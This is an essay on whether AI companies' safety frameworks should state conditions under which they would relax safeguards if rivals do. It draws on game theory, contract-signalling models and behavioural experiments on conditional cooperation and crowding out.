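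The anger also suggests that the unconditional reading had been valuable. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had benefited from it. He wrote that they had used the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment. Habryka remembers people who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and assumed that Anthropic would protect its models from Chinese theft because it had committed to doing so. He thinks some of them would otherwise have chosen a different strategy.

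It is hard to establish how many people relied on the promise, or how heavily. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific accounts he had seen of who promised what and who made plans because of it. Most of the testimony comes from a small community that follows Anthropic closely and knows many of its employees.

Defenders can reply that these people were relying on something Anthropic was not going to deliver, and that earlier candour would have served them better. That is true, but the promise also put pressure on the company while people believed it. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help). This required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated partly because the company had publicly made it a requirement. If the requirement had been openly conditional, a team that was behind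 schedule could have hoped that a competitor's carelessness would release it from the requirement.

The episode is an imperfect test of openness because Anthropic drew attention to a condition while also dropping the pause and lowering its default for future safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now be the first to pass a threshold, whereas the old exception only let it respond to a rival. A reader could have welcomed the candour and still been angry about this change.

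### Why a rival should know the condition

The arguments about competitors draw on older work about conflict between states. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how one side can influence another by committing in advance to a response. A threat can deter the other side only if they learn of it before they act, so a secret plan to retaliate has no deterrent effect, and a footnote that rivals overlook has little.

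One argument for stating conditions openly is that it discourages developers from being the first to drop a safeguard. A developer that drops one to release a model sooner could keep its advantage for a long time if its competitors have promised to maintain their safeguards whatever happens. But if they have announced that they will relax theirs in response, the advantage will be brief, and afterwards everyone will be less safe, including the developer that moved first.

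This kind of deterrence works only on a company that would rather have everyone be careful than have everyone be careless. A company that considers safeguards a pointless expense would be sorry to lose its head start when others dropped their safeguards too, but it would still prefer that outcome to one in which everyone kept them.

Schelling also saw that a threat must come with a promise. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking another step will stop him only if the intruder believes he will be safe standing still. Otherwise, he may as well keep going. A relaxation clause likewise restrains a rival only if the rival believes its own restraint will be returned.

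Assurance matters most between developers that would both prefer to be careful. Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and knowing that the other has the same fear strengthens his own. Two cautious AI developers could abandon their safeguards in the same way, each because it expects the other to go first. If one credibly stated that it would keep its safeguards as long as the other did, it would remove the other's reason to hurry.

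The political scientist Robert Axelrod reached a similar conclusion about clarity in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. The most successful, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod thought its simplicity was one of its strengths, because an opponent could soon work out that cooperation would bring cooperation and that exploitation would not work for long. Some of the cleverer programs followed rules so complicated that their moves looked random, so opponents could not see how cooperating would affect those moves and had no reason to do it.

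Tit for Tat also went back to cooperating as soon as its opponent did. Published clauses tend to be less complete. OpenAI's four conditions cover how it may lower a safeguard but not when it would restore one. They could deter a rival from relaxing its safeguards, but they give a rival that has already done so no clear reason to restore them. A matching-up clause offers assurance more directly. Anthropic has one, which promises to match or exceed strong safety measures under narrow conditions.

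Karnofsky makes surprisingly little use of these arguments. He does not think the race between AI companies currently resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He describes Anthropic's commitments about competitors as a signal of its intentions, with small upsides and downsides, rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem. He expects such commitments to do more if all the relevant companies took a similar approach. For instance, if Anthropic found strong evidence that it had made catastrophic misalignment unlikely, he would expect it to say so publicly and to offer competitors, in private, any evidence it could not publish.

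### When the author can rewrite the policy

Habryka objects that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The objection applies to both conditional and unconditional promises. On this view, a conditional clause neither deters nor reassures anyone, because the company can delete it the day before it applies.

Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings partly answers this. Someone making a threat says they will do something they would rather not do when the time comes, so they have to commit themselves in advance to be believed. In a warning, they say what they will want to do anyway. In both of the games from the first section, a developer whose rival has relaxed does better by relaxing too. A relaxation clause is therefore mostly a warning, and rivals can believe it even though the developer could rewrite it at any time.

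The promise to keep safeguards as long as the rival does is harder to believe. It is still credible in the assurance game, because a developer would hurt itself by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by breaking it, at least in the short run, so rivals need some other reason to trust the promise. An unconditional promise requires even more trust, because the developer would have to keep its safeguards after a rival had dropped theirs. Habryka's objection is therefore serious for assurance but minor for deterrence, and it gives no reason to prefer unconditional promises.

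Revising a policy is also difficult, which gives a promise some of the force it lacks on paper. Karnofsky began pushing for the third version in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it through. Mowshowitz thinks the old commitments were hard to break because breaking them would provoke the kind of public anger that followed. Karnofsky would like some of that difficulty to remain, but he wants people to judge a revision on its merits without presuming that it is bad to loosen a commitment. If they did, revisions would become easier, and competitors would have less reason to believe any promise of restraint in a safety framework. Anyone who defends stating conditions openly because it reassures competitors should therefore want companies to face consequences for breaking their promises.

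Companies may face almost no consequences for small revisions. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stronger protections, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the accompanying security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor. An explicit condition can help because outsiders can check whether the company acted in the circumstances it had specified, but only if the company leaves the condition unchanged.

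Some non-binding goals seem to work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a target of finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the target in October, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company will work hard towards an ambitious but achievable public goal. However, people doubt promises to hold back a model while competitors release theirs, and this goal did not require Anthropic to do that.

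In February, according to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic did hold back later in the year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it was also pausing the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

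Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is too early to tell whether this delay qualifies. The delay does show that a company can restrain itself without promising to. But a competitor deciding whether to keep its own safeguards needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and it can learn little about that from a delay Anthropic can end at will.

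## What a clause tells others to expect

Rivals cannot see what a developer will do under pressure, so they have to infer it from what the developer publishes. Critics of relaxation clauses assume that rivals will infer something bad. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied the similar question of what people conclude when someone puts a term into a contract or leaves it out. Their models show when a clause would lower confidence in its author, and experiments suggest that such conclusions can change how people behave. In most of the experiments, however, people learn what others have already done, whereas a clause states only what its author would do in a situation that may never arise.

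### Terms that people avoid asking for

Someone about to marry may want a prenuptial agreement and still not ask for one, because asking would suggest doubts about the marriage. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling*, showed that people can leave useful terms out of business contracts for a similar reason. In her model, the party offering a contract knows something the other does not, such as how risky the project is. The offering party would like a term that protects them if the project fails. But the people who most want that protection are the ones who expect failure, so asking for it makes the other party suspect that the project is risky.

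Suppose, with invented numbers, that the term costs 2 to draft and enforce, and is worth 8 to someone with a bad project and 3 to someone with a good one. If the other party could tell the projects apart, both owners would include the term. If the other party cannot, anyone who asks for the term will seem to have a bad project and will have to pay 4 more for the deal. The owner of the bad project still gains 2 by asking. The owner of the good project would lose 3, so she leaves the term out and carries the risk herself. Spier proved more generally that when drafting or enforcement is costly, private information leads people to write less complete contracts than they would if everyone knew the facts.

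A relaxation clause resembles such a term because it protects its author against falling behind. A developer that expects to relax its safeguards gains more from the clause than one determined to keep them. It also risks more by omitting it, as Anthropic found in February 2026, when people accused it of breaking a promise they had taken to be unconditional. A determined developer does not run that risk, so it could omit the clause to avoid suspicion.

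The comparison is loose, though, because a paragraph in a safety framework takes almost no effort to write, and company lawyers like to reserve rights that nobody plans to use. A determined developer may therefore publish a clause too, and the damage to its reputation depends on how often determined developers do so.

### How far confidence falls

Suppose that half of all developers are steadfast and keep their safeguards with probability 0.9. The other half are matchers, which relax when a competitor has relaxed, as happens half the time, so they keep their safeguards with probability 0.5. A rival that cannot tell which kind of developer it faces expects it to keep its safeguards with probability 0.70, the average of the two.

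Suppose that 20% of steadfast developers and 80% of matchers publish a relaxation clause. Out of 100 developers, 10 steadfast ones and 40 matchers have a clause, so a developer with a clause is steadfast with probability 0.2. The rival's expectation falls from 0.70 to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. If the rival needs a probability of at least 0.60 to keep its own safeguards, as it might in the assurance game described earlier, the clause leads it to relax safeguards it would otherwise have kept. If both kinds of developer publish clauses equally often, the rival learns nothing from a clause and still expects 0.70.

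| What the rival sees | Chance that the developer is steadfast | Chance that it keeps its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No developer publishes clauses | 50% | 0.70 |
| This developer has a clause | 20% | 0.58 |
| This developer has none, but others do | 80% | 0.82 |
| A clause, which both kinds publish equally often | 50% | 0.70 |

The critics leave out the third row. If publishing a clause lowers confidence in a developer, not publishing one must raise it, and the average stays at 0.70. A more nervous rival that needs 0.75 to keep its safeguards would relax them against every developer if nobody published clauses. Once some developers do, it keeps its safeguards when it faces one that doesn't. Clauses can therefore increase or reduce restraint, depending on how much reassurance rivals need.

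The effect on the rival that needs 0.60 also requires matchers to be more than three times as likely as steadfast developers to publish a clause. The rival's expectation drops below 0.60 only if fewer than a quarter of the developers with clauses are steadfast. Such a difference is plausible if each company drafts its framework with its own intentions in mind, but less plausible if companies copy one another's frameworks, as many copied Anthropic's.

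So far the example treats the developers' behaviour as fixed, but a clause may change it. If rivals hold back because they know that a matcher would follow them, matchers will relax less often. If the probability that a matcher keeps its safeguards rises from 0.50 to 0.525, the expectation returns to 0.60, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.60. For this, the clause would have to prevent only one in twenty of the matchers' relaxations, but restoring the original 0.70 would require preventing six in twenty. In this example, even weak deterrence could make up for a modest loss of confidence, though whether clauses deter anyone is a separate question.

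### What a rule reveals about everyone else

A reader may also draw conclusions about people other than the author. *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs* (Sliwka, 2007) describes an employer who can either trust an employee, for instance by paying a fixed wage, or control them by tying pay to results. Some employees are selfish and some are fair, whatever they believe about others. Conformists behave fairly only if they think most people in those two groups are fair. The employer knows from earlier employees how common fairness is, but a new employee does not. If the employer chooses control, a conformist may conclude that most people shirk and start shirking too.

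Trust can have the opposite effect, but only if a pessimistic employer would not have pretended to trust. Invented payoffs show when that is the case. A fair employee is worth 10 to the employer under control and 9 under trust, and a selfish one is worth 6 under control and 2 under trust. If she knew which kind she had, she would always choose control. But conformists are worth 6 if control makes them selfish and 9 if trust makes them fair. Let *h* be the share of conformists and *f* the share of fair people among the rest. Trust is the better choice if

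3*h* > (1 − *h*)(4 − 3*f*).

The left side is her gain from the conformists. The right side is her loss from the others, 4 for each selfish employee and 1 for each fair one. An optimist, who knows that 80% of the others are fair, will trust if conformists make up more than 35% of employees. A pessimist, who knows that only 30% are fair, will trust if they make up more than 51%. Between 35% and 51%, only the optimist trusts, so an employer's trust is good evidence that most of the others are fair. Above 51%, the pessimist would trust as well, to win over the conformists, and a conformist could no longer conclude anything from an employer's trust.

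The employer's choice is informative because she has seen how others behave, whereas a developer mostly has inside knowledge about itself. OpenAI's competitors know their own plans better than OpenAI does, so they can learn little about the industry from its clause. A start-up writing its first framework, or a legislator who assumes that a leading company knows what the others are doing, might learn more.

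*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) extended this reasoning to legislation. In its model, people decide whether to do something costly for the public good by weighing their own concern for others, any reward or penalty, and what others will think of them. The lawmaker knows more about society than they do. If she knows that most people already behave well, she can keep penalties light, which conveys that "everyone does it, except disreputable people". Heavy penalties suggest that compliance is poor. But if people are unsure how harmful an act is, rather than how common it is, heavy penalties usefully suggest that the harm is great.

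OpenAI's clause is ambiguous in the same way. It allows OpenAI to lower a safeguard after a rival's release, which a reader could take as a sign that OpenAI expects such releases. But the reader could also conclude that OpenAI thinks the safeguard does little good once a rival has released a similar model without it. A company that concludes this might value its own safeguards less, even if it doesn't expect OpenAI to behave any worse.

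Bénabou and Tirole also consider an official who may have evidence about how people behave and will publish it only if it is encouraging. People who understand this distrust her silence, especially if they think she probably has the evidence. On this reasoning, a developer that would relax under pressure should keep that to itself. But silence will not help it much if its rivals believe that every company has a breaking point, because they would not then give a developer without a clause the 0.82 of the worked example.

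Adopting a rule can lead others to expect more cooperation. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006) in which members of a group could each contribute to a common pot. A penalty too small to deter free-riding had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the members voted for it, largely because the vote led them to expect more of one another. Some developers would realistically adopt no framework if it could not include a clause. A rival may reasonably expect more restraint from a company that has made a promise with an exception than from one that has promised nothing.

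### Experiments on the choice of terms

Danilov and Sliwka (2013), in *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?*, tested Sliwka's theory in a Cologne laboratory. Each principal offered an agent either a fixed wage of €5 or a contingent wage, which paid €5 only if a project succeeded. The agent then chose an effort between 0 and 100, which was also the percentage chance that the principal would earn €12. Effort cost the agent money, so a selfish agent with a fixed wage would have chosen zero. One group of principals knew nothing about how agents behaved. The other group first saw what ten earlier agents had done. Their own agents knew this but did not see the figures.

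Under the fixed wage, the 30 agents with uninformed principals chose an average effort of 35.4, and the 30 with informed principals chose 52.9, although the payoffs were identical. The agents seem to have reasoned that nobody who had seen a lot of shirking would offer a fixed wage. Only 6% of informed principals did offer one. The experimenters could still measure the response because every agent had to state an effort for both contracts before learning which one the principal had chosen.

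The critics' argument depends on the opposite effect, in which a distrustful term makes people behave worse. This did not appear in the first experiment, where effort under the contingent wage was 42.6 with uninformed principals and 48.6 with informed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Danilov and Sliwka suspected that agents simply expected the contingent wage. They ran the experiment again with 28 agents per group and charged principals €2 for choosing the contingent wage, so that only those who had seen a good deal of selfishness should want it. This time average effort under the contingent wage fell from 46.9 with uninformed principals to 35.0 with informed ones, while under the fixed wage it still rose, from 28.5 to 41.8.

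In another experiment, principals could require a minimum contribution of 10 points out of 120. Agents gave less when an informed principal imposed the minimum (16.2 points compared with 22.2), but the evidence for this difference was weak. All these samples were small, and the comparisons used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. The journal version of *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2017) keeps the main finding that effort is substantially higher when an informed principal chooses the fixed wage.

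If safety frameworks work the same way, a clause is bad news only to the extent that it surprises people. OpenAI's April 2025 clause probably surprised more readers than a similar one would now. As clauses become normal, rivals should learn less from seeing one and more from noticing that a developer has left it out.

*Sanctions that Signal* (Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, 2011) uses a game that is closer to the developers' situation because it is a form of assurance game. Two players each choose an effort between 110 and 170. Each receives the lower of the two efforts, minus 85% of their own. They earn 25.5 each if both choose 170 and 16.5 each if both choose 110. But a player who chooses 170 while the partner chooses 110 loses 34.5, so high effort is worthwhile only for someone who expects it from the partner.

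The 243 participants played in groups of three. Two players each chose an effort level, and the third member earned more when the lower of the two efforts was higher. After the first round, the experimenters imposed a fine for low effort in some groups. The fine cut the net cost of each extra unit of effort from 0.85 to 0.35, but it was too small to make high effort the best choice regardless of what the partner did. In other groups, the third member saw both players' first efforts and decided whether to introduce the same fine. The players did not learn what their partner had done.

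Fines imposed by the experimenters clearly raised effort. Fines chosen by the third member raised effort about as much among players who had started with low effort, but not among those who had started with high effort. The latter apparently took the fine as a sign that their partner had let them down. In the working paper, this bad news cancelled the fine's effect on them, but in the published version, Galbiati and colleagues (2013) report only that it significantly reduced the effect.

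These players had little reason to be so pessimistic. The lower of the two first efforts averaged 135 in groups where the third member chose a fine and 138 in groups where the third member did not, so the decision was almost unrelated to low effort. The players inferred a pattern that was not there, and rivals could make the same mistake about clauses. In the worked example, rivals' confidence stays at 0.70 if both kinds of developer publish equally often and the rivals know this. If they wrongly believe that clauses come mainly from matchers, they will lose confidence anyway.

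The bad news especially affected the cooperative players. Careful developers likewise have the most confidence to lose. A rival that never meant to keep expensive safeguards will not change its plans after reading OpenAI's framework.

### News that others have broken a rule

The evidence that people follow others' bad behaviour is much older and more varied. Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona often carry off pieces of fossilised wood. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2006), in *Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact*, put marked pieces along the paths and changed the signs. One sign said that many past visitors had removed wood, changing the forest, and showed three people doing so. Another asked visitors not to remove any and showed one person taking wood, with a red bar across the picture. Visitors took 7.92% of the marked pieces where the sign mentioned past thefts,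 and 1.67% where it only asked them not to steal. Cialdini later gave a figure of 2.92% for paths without a sign, so telling visitors that many others had taken wood seems to have increased theft.

This famous result may depend on very few thefts. The percentages match 19, 4 and 7 stolen pieces out of 240, which would be 30 in all. The signs also differed in their pictures and in whether they included a request.

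Signs that one rule has been broken can make people more likely to break another. Bénabou and Tirole describe field experiments by Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), who left a €5 note sticking out of a letterbox. 13% of people took it when the surroundings were clean, and 23% did when litter lay on the ground. If developers react similarly, news that a competitor had relaxed its protections against cyberattacks might weaken their commitment to other safeguards too.

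In *Do the Right Thing: But Only If Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested which of her two kinds of expectation matters more. Participants divided a sum of money between themselves and a stranger who had no say. Beforehand, some learned how most earlier participants had divided it, some learned how most people thought it should be divided, and some learned both. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow what others had done. This suggests that if one AI company visibly relaxed its safeguards, its example could influence other developers more than substantial agreement that safeguards matter.

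People might copy bad behaviour only because it suggests that nobody will punish them. *Lifting the Veil of Ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015) removed that explanation by having more than 400 people roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they reported, so they could lie with no risk of being caught. Those who learned that lying had been common in an earlier study lied more. However, *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) also changed what people believed about others' reports and found no clear effect on what they reported themselves.

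### How many people match what others do

News about others' behaviour matters much only if many people adjust their own behaviour to it. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, measured how many do. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the group gained from a contribution but the contributor lost. The students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three.

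Half of the participants contributed more if the others did. About 30% contributed nothing whatever the others did, and most of the rest raised their contributions as the others gave more, up to a point, and then lowered them. Many later studies have used the same method. *Conditional Cooperation: Review and Refinement* (Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk, 2018) reviewed 17 of them and found that conditional cooperators were the largest group, at roughly 60%, and that hardly anyone contributed a substantial amount regardless of what the others did.

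However, some of this matching may come from confusion. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016), in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, had people play against computers, which could not benefit from anyone's generosity. Many matched the computers' contributions anyway. They may have misunderstood how to earn the most, or copied the computers because they had no better idea.

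The conditional cooperators also tended to give a little less than the others did, and this shortfall compounds in repeated play. If each member of a group gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall by almost half in six rounds, even though everyone considers themselves cooperative. This resembles the earlier example of two companies that each underrate the other's safeguards.

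Each student's table is in effect a competitor-conditional clause, with a planned response for every level of the others' restraint. The experiment shows that many people have such conditions, which supports the defenders' claim that clauses only make existing conditions visible. But group members never saw one another's tables, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to reading them before deciding.

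*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment on matching in an imagined AI race. Paired participants played rival companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds themselves. But the winner could lose everything in a setback, and the chance of this grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

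The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 58% of the time, and the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's move in the previous round. In a model without interactions between the predictors, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. At that ratio, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one.

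Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. The pattern was weaker in the statistical model they had planned beforehand and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). They also caution that each move depends on everything that came before, so the figures do not isolate the effect of a single move.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The result fits Anthropic's fear that a careful company will come under pressure once others pull ahead, but supports it only weakly.

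The game also leaves out the main reason for AI safeguards, which is to protect other people. An Unsafe winner risked only their own earnings, and in each round two Unsafe players earned twice as much as two Safe ones. Some players may have copied an Unsafe opponent to avoid losing the prize, not out of concern for fairness or norms.

But matching was not always harmful. The researchers built a model in which successful strategies spread, and compared two strategies that copied the opponent's last move. The copier that began with Safe did best when the maximum risk was 90%, while the one that began with Unsafe did better when it was 60%. A good deal depends on the first move and on how much a careless winner stands to lose. Two copiers that start with Safe can keep playing it indefinitely, so a conditional policy need not lead to a race to the bottom.

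### A stated condition is not yet a defection

None of these experiments let participants read a rival's policy for situations that had not yet occurred. In the AI race, players saw each other's past moves, payoffs and positions. The visitors in Arizona read about past thefts. If the sign had instead quoted one visitor who intended to take wood only if the people ahead did, other visitors would have learned something about that person, but not how much wood was missing.

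People can also follow a norm perfectly when their compliance is conditional. Everyone in the bus queue described earlier may be prepared to push as soon as others do, and know that the others are too, yet still wait their turn all day.

Readers can still learn something from a published condition. They may assume that a company would not write a clause for something it considered very unlikely. They may also learn what the company considers acceptable. If a respected developer treats relaxation as a legitimate response to a careless rival, others may expect less blame for relaxing too. That changes their normative expectations, which had less influence than actual conduct in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment. Reading a clause therefore probably has a smaller effect than seeing a rival relax, although the difference is hard to estimate without a direct test.

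The AI race game could be used to test what a conditional promise leads others to expect. Before the first round, some players could promise to stay Safe, some could promise to do so only as long as their opponent did, and others could say nothing. The experimenters could then ask the opponents what they expected and compare their first moves, made before anyone had relaxed their restraint. They could assign the promises at random in one group and let players choose them in another, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who chooses it.

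The existing experiments apply more directly to the moment when a developer uses its clause. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge this publicly, so its rivals would learn that another company had released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards and that OpenAI was lowering its own in response. News like this made people in the experiments less cooperative. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards in secret, the news would not spread until someone noticed. The acknowledgement would let the public see what OpenAI is doing, but it would also give other developers a new example to follow.

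## Whether a stated exit turns a duty into a transaction

The trade claim is that a relaxation clause turns a duty into part of a bargain. This could weaken a safety norm even if no rival read the clause, because it might change how people inside the company think about their own safeguards. In the earlier model, the clause would lower *d*, the value a developer places on its duty. A developer with no excuse for relaxing keeps its safeguards if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above (1 − *d*)/2. If *d* is 0.6, that threshold is 0.2. If a clause reduced *d* to 0.2, the threshold would rise to 0.4. A developer that thought its rival had a 30% chance of keeping safeguards would then relax its own, although it had learned nothing new about the rival.

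Economists and psychologists call this kind of weakening crowding out. Most of their evidence concerns money, such as payments for things people used to do for free or fines for things they used to avoid out of consideration. A smaller group of experiments tests contracts with written exit terms, which are closer to a relaxation clause.

### Late parents and nuclear waste

The best-known study took place in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late from day care and a teacher had to stay behind. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late parents at ten private centres for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. Lateness at the six centres rose to almost twice its earlier level, and it did not fall when they dropped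 the fine after twelve weeks.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as something they had bought. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty can change what people know. The agreement between parents and centres did not specify what would happen to parents who came late. A mother who had feared that the manager might eventually turn her child away now knew that being late would cost her 10 shekels.

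Either explanation could account for why parents kept arriving late after the fine ended. They would remember how mild the manager had been, and they would not easily go back to thinking of the extra time as a favour. If relaxation clauses work the same way, deleting one may not undo its effect. Anthropic removed its own clause, which was in a footnote, in February 2026, but employees who had read it might still remember that the company once treated its safeguards as negotiable. However, few people seem to have noticed the footnote.

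The fine was also small. In the model, a fine improves behaviour if it is larger than the drop in *d* it causes. Today in Econ (2007), an economics blog, points out that researchers had not tested large incentives, so a heavy fine might have worked in Haifa even if it weakened the parents' sense of duty. A relaxation clause contains no fine, so nothing inside the company would offset even a small drop in *d*.

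Offering payment can also make people less willing to accept a burden. In the 1990s, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, with and without compensation. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study, offering money reduced acceptance from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206. The amount offered made no difference. These were survey answers, so nobody was paid or had to live near the site as a result.

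### How a price could weaken a motive

A price may lead people to think of lateness as a service rather than a discourtesy. They would then ask whether being late is worth 10 shekels, instead of whether it is fair to the teacher.

People may also resent losing their self-determination. *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2012) describes an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in which an agent decided how productive to be for a principal. Agents were fairly generous when nobody set a minimum or when the experimenters set one. They gave much less when the principal set one, and said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

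A payment can also deprive people of a chance to show good character. A resident who accepts a waste site without payment shows her neighbours that she is public-spirited. If everyone who accepts it is paid, the neighbours can't tell whether she did it for the money.

Only the explanation that people come to see the situation differently applies easily to a relaxation clause. The clause does not control the developer, which wrote it to give itself more freedom. It may even make it easier for the developer to show good character, because keeping a safeguard that the policy allows it to drop shows more goodwill than keeping one because of a promise. The claim that a stated exit turns a duty into a transaction therefore depends mainly on whether the clause leads people to see safeguards as a business matter.

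### Ethical decisions and business decisions

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick studied this kind of change directly in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), using a setting that resembles the one AI developers face. Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose firms had agreed to run expensive equipment that cleaned their emissions. Some faced a weak system of inspections and fines for breaking the agreement, and others faced none. Tenbrunsel and Messick report that the weak sanctions led to less cooperation than no sanctions. In the second of their three studies, the sanctions also led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one.

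Tenbrunsel later wrote, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), that more than 94% of people who saw a decision as an ethical one behaved ethically, compared with about 44% of those who saw the same decision as a business one. If an exit clause reduced the share of a company's staff who see safeguards as an ethical matter from 80% to 60%, then at those rates the share who behaved ethically would fall from about 84% to 74%.

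That calculation probably overstates the effect. People who already mean to cooperate may be more inclined to call the decision ethical, so changing how people see it would not change their behaviour by the full 50 points. But how people see a decision does seem to have some influence of its own. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022) showed in *It's Just Business* that it affected whether people misrepresented facts. Business and ethical frames differed in how much people weighed costs against benefits and how much they cared about others. When the researchers manipulated these ways of thinking directly, they could increase or reduce misrepresentation.

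The polluting firms faced a sanction, whereas a relaxation clause gives permission. Even a sanction too weak to deter anyone signals that breaking the agreement is wrong, and permission to relax does not. However, OpenAI's clause attaches conditions, including a public acknowledgement, that make relaxing look like something the company has to justify.

### When the contract provides a way out

Contract law offers a closer parallel. In the United States, a seller who breaks a contract usually has to cover the buyer's loss but does not have to deliver the goods. *Demand for Breach* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) describes a seller who has promised a widget for $100 to a buyer whose next best option costs $110. If someone else offers $111, the seller can accept, pay the first buyer $10 in damages and still be $1 better off. Economists call this an efficient breach because the seller gains and the buyer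 loses nothing.

Most people do not think of contracts this way. *Expecting Specific Performance* (Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell, 2023) found that ordinary people expect a court to give them exactly what the other side promised. Fewer expected this after reading that courts sometimes award money instead.

Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, tested whether people are more willing to break a contract when it has a liquidated damages clause, which states in advance what a party must pay for breaking it. In online questionnaires, participants imagined that they had made a deal and could now profit by breaking it, and gave the lowest profit for which they would do so. Some read a contract with the clause, while others read the same contract without it and learned that "the law of contracts" would determine the damages. Those who read the clause were willing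 to break the contract for a smaller profit.

In the first of the three experiments, 99 participants considered a deal to hire a restaurant for a party and another to train a temp agency's staff. In the second, people were more willing to break a contract if it had a penalty clause, even though breaking it then cost them more. In the third, participants answered nine questions about how they had reached their decisions.

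This result helps the critics because the clause did not make breaking the contract any cheaper. Wilkinson-Ryan later explained that the comparison group knew the law provided the same damages but still thought they ought to perform. Some participants said that breaking the contract would be less wrong with the clause because the other party would not be blindsided. She concludes that the parties take such a clause to mean that the usual norm of keeping promises does not apply and that their agreement has become a promise to perform or pay.

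A liquidated damages clause still describes leaving the deal as a breach. Seligman (2019), in *Moral Diversity and Efficient Breach*, tested an exit clause, which lets a party leave for a fee without breaking the contract. People were more willing to use the exit clause than to break a contract, whether or not that contract had a liquidated damages clause. In a second experiment, people were more willing to use an exit clause in a mortgage than to default on a mortgage without one.

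Seligman considers this an advantage. After US house prices collapsed in 2008, many people owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth, and some could have saved a great deal by handing over the house. Only about 5% of those who could still afford the payments chose to default. He attributes much of this restraint to borrowers' belief that they had made a promise, and argues that banks did not hold themselves to the same standard. His data suggest that millions more might have defaulted if their mortgages had contained exit clauses. A critic of relaxation clauses would see this as the problem, because similar wording could free a company from a promise that protects other people.

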